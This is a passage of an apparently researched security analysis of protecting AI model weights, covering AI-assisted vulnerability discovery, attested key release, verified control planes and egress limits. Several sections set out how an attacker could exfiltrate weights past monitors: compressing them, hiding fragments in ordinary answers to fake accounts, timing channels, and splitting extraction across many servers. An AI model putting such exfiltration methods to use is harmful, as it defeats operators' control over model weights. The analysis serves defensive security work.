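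On Linux, the model combined two or more flaws in nearly a dozen cases to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. It also found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but it couldn't exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues attribute this failure to Linux's several layers of defence.

The model also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor that cloud providers use in production. A malicious guest could corrupt the monitor's memory on the host, even though the monitor's developers had used a memory-safe language. The model could not turn the flaw into a working escape, but Carlini and colleagues say an attacker could easily use it to disrupt the host.

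Carlini and colleagues suggest that defences which mainly make an attack tedious will weaken, because models can do tedious work quickly. They expect hard barriers to remain useful. A proof is a hard barrier for the code it covers, because a longer search won't find implementation errors that the proof has ruled out. But a model can also search the startup code, device handling and specification, where a proof may offer no protection.

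#### Findings and published vulnerabilities

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims. Outsiders could check few of the details when Carlini and colleagues published them, because over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unfixed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*, these were candidates, of which reviewers had confirmed 1,726 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

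Nanos and colleagues looked for the effect in public vulnerability records and mostly didn't find it. The number of vulnerabilities published each quarter for PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker did not surge. Linux was on course for a record monthly number in August 2026, but its June number was about average.

Nanos and colleagues did find a significant rise among organisations in Project Glasswing compared with others. But those organisations may want to advertise their membership by reporting many fixes, and the researchers admit that they ran many tests, some of which could look significant by chance. Published vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software had also risen, which the researchers thought was most likely because this software changes quickly and has more users than before.

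Both sets of figures could be accurate because they measure different things. A message on the Openwall security mailing list (2026) quotes Anthropic's public count from 22 May. Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects, which had fixed 97, and only 88 of those had a public identifier or advisory. Discoveries could therefore have increased greatly while the published totals barely changed.

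Later totals are higher but hard to interpret. In October 2026, Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cited the security company Depthfirst's count of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published so far that year. Most of these are probably of little use to an attacker, because Linux developers assign vulnerability identifiers to a very wide range of bug fixes. Heiser, using a different list, puts critical Linux vulnerabilities at about ten a year.

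#### Two escapes from virtual machines

Two cases from 2026 give a better idea of what a proved hypervisor could do. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* describes Januscape, a flaw in KVM's older code for managing a guest's memory. Most servers use that code only when they run one virtual machine inside another. An attacker in a guest could use the flaw to take over the host and every other virtual machine on it.

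The SeKVM and Nitro proofs focus on memory isolation, and a complete proof should rule out an error like Januscape in the code it covers. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim found Januscape, and SC Media doesn't credit AI with the discovery.

AI did help researchers find the second case, PwnEscape, which they disclosed in October. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that the search took three days and less than $700 of queries to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and other tools. People directed the search and checked the results. The researchers read some host memory on a hosting company's production servers and took full control of a host in their own laboratory.

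iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* places the flaw in the host's Linux networking code. KVM was not at fault, and neither was Firecracker, the virtual machine monitor in the demonstration. The researchers had also run Firecracker without the restrictions that its developers recommend for production. AWS said that the flaw did not affect its own EC2, Lambda and Fargate services.

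A proof that covered only KVM would not have prevented PwnEscape, but a design like SeKVM, which treats the host's Linux kernel as hostile, would probably have kept the other virtual machines' memory private. That protection would come both from keeping the host's networking code out of the trusted computing base and from verifying the small core.

#### Finding flaws faster than developers fix them

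Suppose AI makes attacks easier and doubles the chance that each step in the earlier invented example succeeds, to 40% for a framework breach, 50% for an escape and 10% for a device bypass. The unproved cluster's risk would rise from 5.8% to 22%. If the proof still kept the chance of escape at 1%, the proved cluster's risk would rise from 1.2% to about 4.4%. The proof would prevent far more thefts than before, but the proved cluster would still be less safe than it was before attacks became easier.

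Defenders can use the same models, and Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. A hypervisor is small enough that repeated AI searches can find many of its flaws, and fixing them would narrow the gap between an unverified hypervisor and a verified one. But a search can't show that no flaws remain, and each flaw it finds needs a fix that operators must install. After PwnEscape, operators had to update and restart their host machines, and some Linux distributions were still preparing the update at the end of October.

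For now, developers are falling further behind in fixing reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects by 2 November and knew of fixes for 629. The number without a known fix had grown from about 1,500 in May to almost 4,500.

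## What can a verified control plane protect while the tensor data path stays unverified?

Developers can't fix the flaws in AI software as fast as AI models find them, and the tensor data path is far too large for anyone to prove correct soon. An operator can instead assume that attackers will sometimes take over a worker, one of the machines that run jobs, and try to limit what else they can access. The control plane is mostly responsible for this, since it releases keys, grants permissions and assigns jobs to machines.

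A verified control plane can stop an attacker from using a compromised worker to collect the keys to every other model, but it can't protect the weights that worker is already using. It works best when the verified component holds what the attacker wants. A key service can withhold a key, while a scheduler can only send workers instructions about what to run.

### How a worker gets a key

A laboratory can encrypt a model's weights before storing them and keep the key in a separate key management service. Someone who copies the stored file then can't read the weights without the key. The worker that runs the model also needs the key, so the service must determine when to release it.

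Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) bases this decision on confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide a workload's memory from the host operating system, hypervisor and operator. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar design for Kubernetes GPU clusters.

The process begins with a measured boot, in which each stage of startup computes a fingerprint, m, of the next piece of software before running it. The hardware then replaces the value r in a special register with H(r, m), where H is a hash function. Software can add to this record but can't erase it, so in practice two machines end with the same value only if they loaded the same software in the same order.

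When the worker asks for a key, the verifier sends it a nonce, a random number used only once. The worker's hardware signs a report that contains the nonce, the measurements and a temporary public key. Only the protected virtual machine has the matching private key. An attacker can't reuse an old report because its nonce would be wrong. NVIDIA's version includes evidence about the processor, the GPU, the guest software and the workload.

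The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values that the operator and software supplier registered. It rejects the request if, for example, the firmware is unexpected or someone has turned off a security feature.

The laboratory has encrypted the weights with a data key, D, and encrypted D with a master key that never leaves the service. If the report passes, the service decrypts D, encrypts it again with the worker's temporary public key and sends it back. The host passes the message along but can't read it. The worker then recovers D and decrypts the weights inside the protected virtual machine.

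A proof of the key service could show that it never releases D without a valid signature, a fresh nonce and measurements that satisfy the policy, and that the master key never leaves the service. But the measurements identify the software that the worker loaded, not whether that software has flaws. They stay the same when an attacker exploits an undiscovered bug in the serving engine. An attacker who takes over the running engine can therefore read D and the weights, and can often request D again and pass every check.

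NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application vulnerabilities among the risks that its design doesn't cover. An operator can still shut down a workload or refuse to run it.

For each job to have its own key, the report must also identify the job. NVIDIA includes the workload and its identity in the evidence. However, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, write that Confidential Containers, the open-source software on which NVIDIA's design is based, attests only the guest's operating-system software, not the individual containers. They propose an alternative, and NVIDIA's flow may add checks that Confidential Containers lacks. An operator should find out whether it does, because a verifier that can't distinguish two jobs with the same guest software might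 give one job the other's key.

### Who controls the key service

The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient option for a model's owner, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe what an attacker could do after taking over the owner's administrator account. The attacker could find the encrypted weights, edit the key policy to give themselves access and ask the service to decrypt them. A proof that the service works correctly wouldn't prevent this, because the service would be correctly applying the policy the attacker had edited.

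The owner could instead run the service on a separate machine, so that control of the cloud account would no longer be enough to change the policy. The owner would then have to protect the keys and check attestation reports without mistakes. Both tasks are hard, but they are small and well defined, which makes them good candidates for formal verification.

The owner can also run the key service inside the same protected environment as the model, so the key never leaves that environment. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a RAND report on securing model weights effectively requires this for models that need protection from the most capable states. But this puts the key service very close to the unverified serving engine, so the owner needs some way to separate them.

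Wherever the key service runs, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the key to decrypt the weights. For especially dangerous models, the owner could also keep the service offline except when a worker needs to load the weights. An attacker with valid credentials would then have less time to use them.

### Verified security modules

A hardware security module stores keys and uses them on request without revealing them. NVIDIA's reference design lets the key service use one. In 2022, researchers at MIT published Knox, a method for verifying such modules, including their circuits and the timing of their responses. They used it on three simple modules, including one that generates one-time login codes, but a module for a cluster would have to do much more.

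*VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) presents a verified software module that could separate keys from a serving engine on the same worker. The module runs inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD processors, which encrypt the virtual machine's memory and divide its software into privilege levels. The module runs at the highest level and the guest operating system at a lower one.

At the guest's request, VeriSMo can create a key based on the guest's measurements and encrypt or decrypt data with it, but it never gives the guest the key. It also produces attestation reports and can lock the guest's kernel so that nobody can add code to it.

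The proof assumes that the attacker controls both the hypervisor and the guest operating system. The proof is difficult because the hypervisor can interrupt VeriSMo at any moment and change which physical memory belongs to the virtual machine. Zhou and colleagues first described the machine in logic and proved that VeriSMo's private memory stays safe as long as each of VeriSMo's hardware operations meets certain conditions. They then proved that its Rust code always meets those conditions.

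According to the resulting theorems, other software can't read VeriSMo's secrets in unencrypted form. When VeriSMo reads its own private memory, the read either returns the value VeriSMo stored there or fails. The read can fail because a hostile hypervisor can always take memory away or stop the virtual machine.

While verifying the code, Zhou and colleagues found a flaw that could let the guest, with a hostile hypervisor's help, read one of VeriSMo's secret keys. AMD's unverified module had the same flaw. The fix was to erase a page of memory before giving it to the guest. They reported the flaw to AMD in May 2023, and AMD fixed it, but it remained in an early version of COCONUT, another module that had reused AMD's code. As with SeKVM, proving security exposed a flaw that a proof of functional correctness alone might have missed.

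VeriSMo's proofs still depend on the correctness of the processor, the proofs' description of it, the Rust compiler and Verus, the verification tool. They also rely on an encryption library that others had already verified. VeriSMo caused almost no slowdown in general Unix benchmarks, which didn't test GPU work. It needed a modified version of Linux because the standard version at the time didn't support one of the processor's protections against hostile interrupts.

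An attacker who takes over the guest can't copy VeriSMo's key and use it elsewhere. But they can have VeriSMo decrypt anything the key protects, just as the real serving engine would, and they need to do this only once to get the model weights.

### Bugs inside an isolated key service

A key service in its own compartment can still have flaws that the compartment doesn't prevent. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, by the software auditing company Trail of Bits, describes many such flaws. A Nitro Enclave is an isolated virtual machine that takes its processor cores and memory from a customer's existing virtual machine, called the parent. It has no permanent storage and normally communicates only with the parent, through a local connection. Trail of Bits assumes that the attacker controls the parent's kernel and that the hypervisor works correctly. A proof like the one for the Nitro Isolation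 Engine could support the second assumption, but it wouldn't cover the program inside the enclave.

That program might generate predictable keys because it lacks a good source of random numbers. Trail of Bits recommends checking that the enclave is using AWS's hardware generator. The program might also take slightly longer to process some keys than others. The parent can measure these differences almost as precisely as the system clock allows, so network delays won't hide them. In the worst case, the enclave also shares its third-level cache with the parent, which gives an attacker another way to infer secrets.

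An attacker who could set the enclave's clock back might get it to accept an expired certificate. Detailed error messages can also reveal what is happening inside the enclave. A program that handles connections badly may let one user block everyone else, which in a cluster could stop new jobs from getting their keys.

Attestation adds other chances for error. The enclave records its measurements in registers, and software can change some of these registers until it locks them. A program that doesn't check the lock may rely on a value that an attacker can alter, and one that decodes the hardware's reply incorrectly may act on false data.

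Developers could rule out the last two errors by proving the program correct, provided they wrote the right specification. An ordinary proof of functional correctness wouldn't cover the delays and would probably assume that the random numbers are good.

Trail of Bits advises developers to treat a compromise of any part of an enclave as a compromise of the whole. If a model's owner put the key service in the same enclave as the serving engine, a bug in the engine could expose the master key. The owner would be better protected by giving the key service its own enclave or using a module like VeriSMo, which hardware separates from the guest.

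### Access control with Cedar

Cedar is Amazon's open-source language for writing access rules. A program that uses it sends the Cedar engine a request containing who is asking, what they want to do, which resource they want to do it to, and the circumstances, such as the time or the sender's network address. The engine checks the request against the rules and returns a decision to allow or deny it.

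Each rule either permits or forbids something. The engine allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. A laboratory could permit its serving team to use a model's key and forbid contractors to use any key. The engine would then refuse a contractor's request to use the key, even if the contractor had joined the serving team.

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) models the language in Lean, a proof assistant, and proves that it has these properties, that the engine always finishes, and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. Another theorem covers the validator, which checks rules for mistakes such as a reference to a nonexistent attribute. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports that the developers found and fixed four bugs while modelling the validator and proving it correct.

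These proofs apply to the Lean model, but applications run a separate engine written in Rust. The developers give both large numbers of random inputs and check that the answers match. This is strong testing, but it doesn't prove the Rust code correct. They chose Rust because Lean has fewer libraries and few programmers know it.

Cedar can also help people find mistakes in their own rules. A tool translates the rules into formulas that a solver can check for every possible request. An administrator can ask whether a new set of rules gives the same answers as the old one, and the tool either confirms that it does or produces a request that the two sets treat differently. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, these checks took 75 milliseconds on average.

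This would be useful in a cluster, where a rule that gives every worker access to every key may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. But according to NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, the policy in its reference design for key release is written in a different language, Rego, so Cedar's proofs don't apply.

#### Stolen credentials

The Cedar engine doesn't identify the person or program making a request. The application does that first, usually by checking a password or token, and passes the result to the engine. If an attacker uses a token copied from a serving worker, the application will identify the attacker's request as coming from the serving job, and the engine will correctly allow it.

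Rules that check the circumstances of a request can stop some attackers who steal a token. For example, a rule that accepts requests only from the cluster's own network would make the token useless on the attacker's home computer. It wouldn't stop an attacker who is still on the worker and can send requests from an allowed address.

A verified policy engine with the same rules would also have accepted the malicious LiteLLM release in October, because the attacker used two engineers' valid tokens. A tool like Cedar's could have shown LiteLLM's developers which extra requests their relaxed approval rule would allow, but they had relaxed it deliberately.

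The engine also has no effect on a program that doesn't consult it. In the shared monitoring system that the SemiAnalysis auditors found, accurate rules about which customer could see which records would have helped only if the system had checked them before each query.

If the operator discovers that an attacker has taken over a worker, a "forbid" rule can block all of the worker's later requests, even if other rules permit them. The attacker keeps anything the worker has already received.

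### Scheduling with Anvil

Kubernetes relies on programs called controllers. Each one repeatedly compares the current state of part of the cluster with the state the operator wants, then tries to remove any difference. If the operator asks for three copies of a database and one crashes, a controller arranges a replacement.

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Anvil*, developed a way to write such controllers in Rust and verify them. Their main theorem says that if the operator's request stops changing, the cluster will eventually match it and then continue to match it. In temporal logic, for every description d of a desired state:

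□(□desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d))

The symbol □ means "always from now on" and ◇ means "now or at some later time". The formula rules out a common kind of bug. Suppose a controller has to create a network service and then a configuration file, and it crashes between the two steps. If it restarts and treats the existing service as proof that both steps are complete, it never creates the file.

Anvil's main theorem is a liveness property, which means that the controller eventually reaches the desired state. Because keeping tenants apart is a safety property, which must hold at every step, a controller could satisfy the theorem even if it briefly put two tenants on the same machine along the way. And if the operator requested an insecure state, a correct controller would produce it.

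The theorem is about whether records in the cluster's central data store match the desired state. Sun and colleagues model crashes and failed requests, but not a hostile worker that sends false reports. They also assume that faults eventually stop, since a controller that keeps crashing may never finish its work.

Sun and colleagues also used Anvil to prove a safety property of their controller for RabbitMQ, which passes messages between applications. The controller never reduces the number of copies of RabbitMQ, because doing so could lose data. Their other two controllers manage ZooKeeper, which coordinates distributed programs, and Fluent Bit, which collects logs. None of the three is the Kubernetes scheduler, and none of the theorems concerns an attacker.

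Each controller took about two and a half person-months to write and verify, with 4.5 to 7.4 lines of proof for each line of code, far fewer than the first seL4 proof needed. The researchers found one bug, in the ZooKeeper controller, in 993 functional tests of the finished controllers, and none in another 854 tests with deliberate crashes. This suggests that proving a useful property of a small control-plane program is practical, but it doesn't show how much work a proof of the whole scheduler would take.

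One bug found during verification comes closer to a problem between tenants. The RabbitMQ controller could give the same name to network services belonging to two different RabbitMQ clusters. It would then keep changing the service back and forth, and neither cluster would settle into the state its owner had requested. The official RabbitMQ controller had the same bug.

*Kivi*, by Liu, Lim and colleagues, examines how several Kubernetes controllers behave together by checking every possible order of events in a model of the controllers and their settings. This can expose a bad combination of settings, but it doesn't prove that the controllers' code matches the model. *Garen* (2026) examined 51 bugs in which Kubernetes controllers had inconsistent views of the cluster. Many remained unfixed, and developers often rejected fixes because they would break compatibility or slow the system down.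 A proof about one controller may therefore depend on other controllers that still have known bugs.

#### Workers that don't obey

Suppose someone did prove the security property that matters here, that jobs running on the same machine at the same time always belong to the same tenant. The proof would cover the scheduler's assignments, but a separate program on each worker reads those assignments and starts the containers. In NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, the worker and its container runtime likewise launch the protected virtual machine.

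An attacker who controls a worker can ignore the scheduler's assignments, keep running a job it has cancelled, or start programs it has no record of. The attacker can also report that the worker is healthy and empty. If the scheduler then assigns the worker to a new tenant, the attacker may be able to read that tenant's data.

Attackers can sometimes bypass the scheduler on a worker they don't yet control. If the program that starts containers is exposed to the internet, as it was in one cluster in the SemiAnalysis audit, anyone who can send it commands can start containers without having to deceive the scheduler.

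A verified scheduler could still limit what an attacker gains from a compromised worker. If it never assigned another tenant's jobs to that worker, the attacker wouldn't receive those jobs' data or keys through normal job assignment. To reach another tenant's machine, the attacker would have to compromise that machine or find credentials that work on it. This protection lasts only while the worker stays with the same tenant, so the operator has to check and reset the worker before giving it to anyone else.

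### Proving the component that decides or the one that enforces

Each control-plane function needs one component to make decisions and another to enforce them. A compromised worker affects the three functions differently because enforcement happens in different places.

| Function | What decides | What enforces | What a compromised worker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key release | The attestation verifier and its policy | The key service, which can withhold the key | Use or copy every key it has received |
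| Access control | The policy engine | The program that stores the data or performs the action | Make any request that its credentials allow |
| Scheduling | The scheduler | Software on each worker | Ignore the scheduler |

If engineers verify only the component that makes decisions, those decisions may be correct but have no effect, as when a hostile worker ignores a verified scheduler. If they verify only the component that enforces decisions, it may correctly carry out a bad one. For example, a verified storage server will give an intern every team's checkpoints if the policy allows it.

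AWS chose to prove that the Nitro Isolation Engine enforces isolation correctly. This works well because the main rule, that one virtual machine can't read another's private memory, stays the same whatever the unproved hypervisor above the engine does.

Access rules are different because they change with people's jobs and projects. The enforcing component can't determine whether an engineer should still have access to a model, so it has to rely on the policy. Verifying the policy engine is more useful here, provided that the program holding the data checks every request with the engine and enforces its decision.

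The key service is the best candidate of the three because it can enforce its own decisions. A worker can ignore the scheduler, but it can't decrypt a file without the key. If the scheduler mistakenly sends a job to a machine with the wrong firmware, the machine will fail attestation, so the model will stay encrypted.

### One compromised worker

Suppose a laboratory keeps 20 models in encrypted storage, each with its own data key. An attacker exploits a flaw in the serving engine on a worker that runs one of the models. The attacker can read everything in that worker's virtual machine, including its credentials, but hasn't broken into the key service or any other worker.

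In the first version of this cluster, every worker has the same permanent credential, which can fetch all 20 keys from any computer. In the second, each job gets a credential that works for one hour and can fetch only the key for its own model. The key service also requires a fresh attestation report whenever a worker requests a key or renews its credential.

| What the attacker wants | Permanent, shared credential | Short-lived, job-specific credential |
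|---|---|---|
| The weights of the model on this worker | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts and answers that pass through this worker | Yes, while in control of it | Yes, while in control of it |
| False answers or free computing time | Yes, while in control of it | Yes, while in control of it |
| The keys to the other 19 models | Yes | No |
| Keys requested from the attacker's own computer | Yes, until someone revokes the credential | No, because that computer would fail attestation |
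| The key to next month's version of this model | Yes, until someone revokes the credential | Only if the attacker still controls a worker that serves it |

An attacker needs the encrypted files as well as the keys, but workers often have access to the storage system too. One flaw in one serving engine could therefore let an attacker steal all 20 of the laboratory's models if the worker holds the permanent credential, but only one if it holds the job-specific credential.

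The one-hour limit applies to the credential, but the data key never expires. Anyone who copies the key can decrypt the version of the weights it protects for as long as they have the file. Jobs that serve the same stored copy all need the same data key, even if each has its own credential. The laboratory therefore needs to encrypt each new version of the model with a new key.

The one-hour limit on credentials also does little against an attacker who stays on the worker, because the serving engine has to renew its credential every hour and the attacker can let it do so or send the request themselves. The limit helps more against someone who steals credentials in bulk and tries them later. Many one-hour credentials could have expired before the October LiteLLM attacker began testing stolen AWS keys, although attackers who expected this would probably work faster.

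The laboratory could make all of these changes without proving any code correct. A proof would matter if the attacker then attacked the key service, which has to accept requests from the compromised worker. A flaw in how the service reads those requests or checks attestation reports could give the attacker the other 19 keys. A complete proof of that code would rule out such a flaw, whatever the attacker had done to the worker.

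## What protects the weights once an unverified program has decrypted them?

A serving engine needs decrypted weights to answer a prompt. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that these methods can't yet handle the scale and speed that AI models require. Anyone who controls the engine can therefore read the weights, no matter how secure the key service is.

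Confidential computing keeps the host's software and administrators from reading the decrypted weights, but it doesn't protect the weights if the engine itself is compromised. An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the cluster, so an attacker who already has access to the weights can only copy them out slowly. The limit is also much easier to verify, because the component that counts outgoing bytes can be very small. It works only while the weights are much larger than everything the cluster needs to send out.

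### What GPU confidential computing encrypts

The processor's memory encryption doesn't by itself cover the GPU, which is a separate device, and the host might observe the connection that carries the weights to it. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, software in the protected virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the GPU, and puts the result in a shared buffer. The GPU then decrypts the weights into its own private memory, where they stay unencrypted while it uses them. It also turns off debugging tools and performance counters that could reveal what it is computing.

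NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs support confidential computing, which NVIDIA says protects weights and prompts from memory inspection, disk scraping and debugging tools on the host.

Large models also need several GPUs, which exchange data over fast links. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of those links out of their design, but the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires hardware encryption on them.

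In another arrangement, only the GPU can decrypt the weights, and the software on the main processor passes along encrypted data, so the Python framework would not handle the decrypted weights. But some program still has to tell the GPU which operations to run, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine individually permitted operations to leak data. They suggest letting the GPU run only a few large operations that engineers have verified not to leak data, alone or together. This would be a rare case of verification inside the tensor data path, but it is still an idea for future systems.

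### Trusted software inside the protected machine

The protected virtual machine usually contains a Linux kernel, the GPU driver, PyTorch and the serving engine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a flaw in any of this software endangers everything inside the virtual machine. For example, a bug in the code that reads prompts or model files could let an attacker run their own program in the same virtual machine as the decrypted weights. Memory encryption wouldn't protect the weights from that program, because the processor decrypts data for any program running in the virtual machine.

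Attestation doesn't reveal such bugs, and it can help an attacker who has an old version of the software. Suppose a laboratory finds a flaw in its serving software and releases a fixed version, but forgets to remove the old one from the key service's list of approved programs. An attacker can start the old version, pass attestation, exploit the flaw and read the weights.

The expected code can also be malicious. If attackers control the computer that builds the software, they can add a backdoor before anyone records the reference measurements. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which several parties compile the same source code separately and check that they get identical files. Comparing the files would expose a change made during the build, but not a bug in the source code.

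These limits matter for one of NVIDIA's main selling points. The introduction to its reference architecture says that a model's owner "retains exclusive control of model weights" on a customer's premises. That reasonably describes what happens if the customer's administrator tries to read the server's memory. But the customer also chooses the prompts, and a prompt that exploits the engine could give the customer the weights.

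Confidential computing also makes verifying the hypervisor less important for secrecy. If the hardware works, an attacker who takes over the hypervisor still can't read the protected memory. AWS's Nitro Enclaves are an exception, because they rely on the hypervisor for their isolation.

### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, academic researchers published several attacks on confidential computing, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker puts a small device between the processor and its memory. TEE.fail worked on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers, with equipment costing less than $1,000. It extracted keys that Intel processors use to prove they are genuine. TEE.fail also showed that an attacker could use stolen keys to make an unprotected AI workload appear to run under NVIDIA's GPU protection.

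A verified key service wouldn't detect this. It would receive a report with a valid signature and the right measurements, and it would correctly release the key.

Intel and AMD responded that their protections weren't meant to cover physical attacks of this kind, and Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. A technician at a data centre might be able to install such a device, though an attacker on the internet couldn't. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an earlier RAND report requires confidential computing that resists physical attacks for models that need protection from leading state attackers. Until the hardware can resist them, the operator has to rely on locked rooms, tamper detection and checks on staff. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, describes confidential computing as one part of a system for securing weights.

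### A small component at the exit

Suppose an operator puts every machine that handles decrypted weights in one zone, with a single outgoing connection. A limiter on that connection keeps a counter that rises by r bytes each second, up to a maximum of b. It forwards a packet only if the counter is at least as large as the packet, then subtracts the packet's size. In any period of t seconds, the amount of data that leaves is at most

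b + rt

That is the whole security property, and it doesn't depend on PyTorch, GPUs or prompts, so it holds whatever the unverified software in the zone does. Proving it for a small program would be far easier than proving anything useful about a serving engine. The operator could also use a connection that physically can't carry data any faster, which would require no software proof.

Either version works only if there is no other way out. A separation kernel or verified hypervisor could help by letting the engine's virtual machine reach the network only through the limiter. But a GPU server also has fast network cards and a management controller, which might offer a route around the hypervisor. A limiter on separate hardware at the edge of the zone would cover all of these routes, as long as every cable leaving the zone passes through it.

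A byte count also misses information encoded in the timing of packets. An attacker could, for instance, send a packet early to mean 1 and late to mean 0. Sending equal-sized packets at fixed intervals would close most of that channel.

Limiting outbound bandwidth slows the theft of weights. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it out at 10 gigabits a second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 megabyte a second it takes a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At 10 kilobytes a second it takes over three years, by which time the model may be worth little to the thief.

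### How much the cluster needs to send

A limit of 10 kilobytes a second allows 864 megabytes of output a day. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or 5,000 words. That is 30 kilobytes at about six bytes a word, so the limit would serve roughly 29,000 users. Such a limit would suit a laboratory's internal research better than a popular chatbot.

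Large services need to transfer far more data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, write that hundreds of gigabytes often flow in and out of a provider's data centres each day. If 300 gigabytes of that were outgoing and an attacker could use all of it, they could copy out one terabyte of weights in under four days.

The defender can serve more users under the same limit by compressing the answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used language models to compress chatbot text losslessly to about a tenth of its usual encoded size. Asking the model to rewrite the text more briefly reduced the size further. If compression cut the traffic to a tenth, the 10-kilobyte limit could serve about 290,000 users instead of 29,000. Enforcing the limit wouldn't require trusting the compression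 software, because the limiter counts whatever that software outputs.

The same paper tests a more extreme idea. A small model outside the zone drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, and a large model inside answers each with one bit. The 10-kilobyte limit would allow 8,000 of these exchanges every second. Of the problems that the large model could solve but the small one had got wrong, the small model solved between 7% and 72% with the ten answers, depending on the test.

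Those results probably overstate how much the large model's answers help. On one set of school mathematics problems, the small model fixed 23% of its mistakes with the large model's help, but it fixed 19% when it answered its own questions. The large model also had access to the correct solution when it replied, which it wouldn't have with a real user.

### Compression by the thief

Attackers can compress the weights too. Software that serves a model needs weights it can use quickly, but a thief can take a damaged copy and repair it later. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its developers had used. It lost only 1.6% in accuracy on a broad knowledge test. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

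They also suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters might shrink 160-fold. That estimate comes from how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals. It doesn't show that a model restored from such a small file would work well.

| Outgoing speed | 1 terabyte | After 16-fold compression | After 160-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds | 5 seconds |
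| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 17 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 72 days | 7 days |

The table is based on weights that start at 16 bits each, but many services already use fewer bits. Reducing a one-terabyte file of 4-bit weights to 1.15 bits per weight would shrink it only about 3.5-fold.

A thief who wants to avoid detection can't use the whole connection. In the threat model of Brown and colleagues, the defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers sent to fake accounts. The theft then takes

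T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

days, where M is the model's size and c is the fraction that remains after compression. E is the data each account receives in a day, N is the number of accounts and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing each day, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

Suppose the attacker has 100,000 accounts that each receive 30 kilobytes a day, can use a tenth of that data, and faces a 1% chance of detection each day. Stealing one terabyte would take about nine years. With 16-fold compression, the theft would take 208 days and succeed about 12% of the time. With 160-fold compression, it would take 21 days and succeed 81% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why an operator shouldn't base a limit on the size of the uncompressed file.

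Brown and colleagues favour marking the weights so that the owner can identify a stolen copy. Marking takes few resources and is fairly robust, but it helps only after the weights have been stolen.

### Many exits

A limit on each server is much weaker than a limit on the zone. Rinberg and Karvonen describe an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the model from each. If every server could send 10 kilobytes a second, the attacker could extract one terabyte in under three hours.

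The operator has to add up the outgoing traffic from every place that holds the model, including backup sites and other cloud regions. A limit on the total is stricter than a limit on speed because it caps how much anyone can ever steal. But a 10-gigabyte limit would be too high for a one-terabyte model if 160-fold compression worked, because the compressed file would be just over 6 gigabytes.

### Keys and other small secrets

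An egress limit does almost nothing to protect an encryption key, because sending a 32-byte key at 10 kilobytes a second takes about three milliseconds. This is a serious problem for the design in which the key service sends a data key to the worker and the encrypted weights sit in ordinary cloud storage. An attacker could take over the engine, send out the key, and download the encrypted weights over a connection the limiter doesn't cover.

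The limit is useful only if the operator also keeps the encrypted copy behind it or keeps the key from the engine. VeriSMo, the verified module, could decrypt the weights for the engine without revealing the key. The engine would still get the decrypted weights, but an attacker would have to send out the weights themselves rather than just the key. The operator also has to deal with unencrypted copies left over from training, which no limit on the serving zone would protect.

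### Theft by repeated querying

An attacker can also learn about the model from its answers, without breaking into anything. Brown and colleagues cite research in which people recovered a model's exact final layer by querying it, and other research in which they trained new models on an existing model's answers. They say models trained this way usually perform much worse than the original.

An egress limit can slow this down, but it restricts customers and people collecting training data alike. Rinberg and Carrell acknowledge that compression, by putting more useful information into each bit, also lets an attacker extract more. Per-account limits and checks for suspicious usage patterns are more relevant here than a proof that the limiter is correct.

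### Checking answers for hidden data

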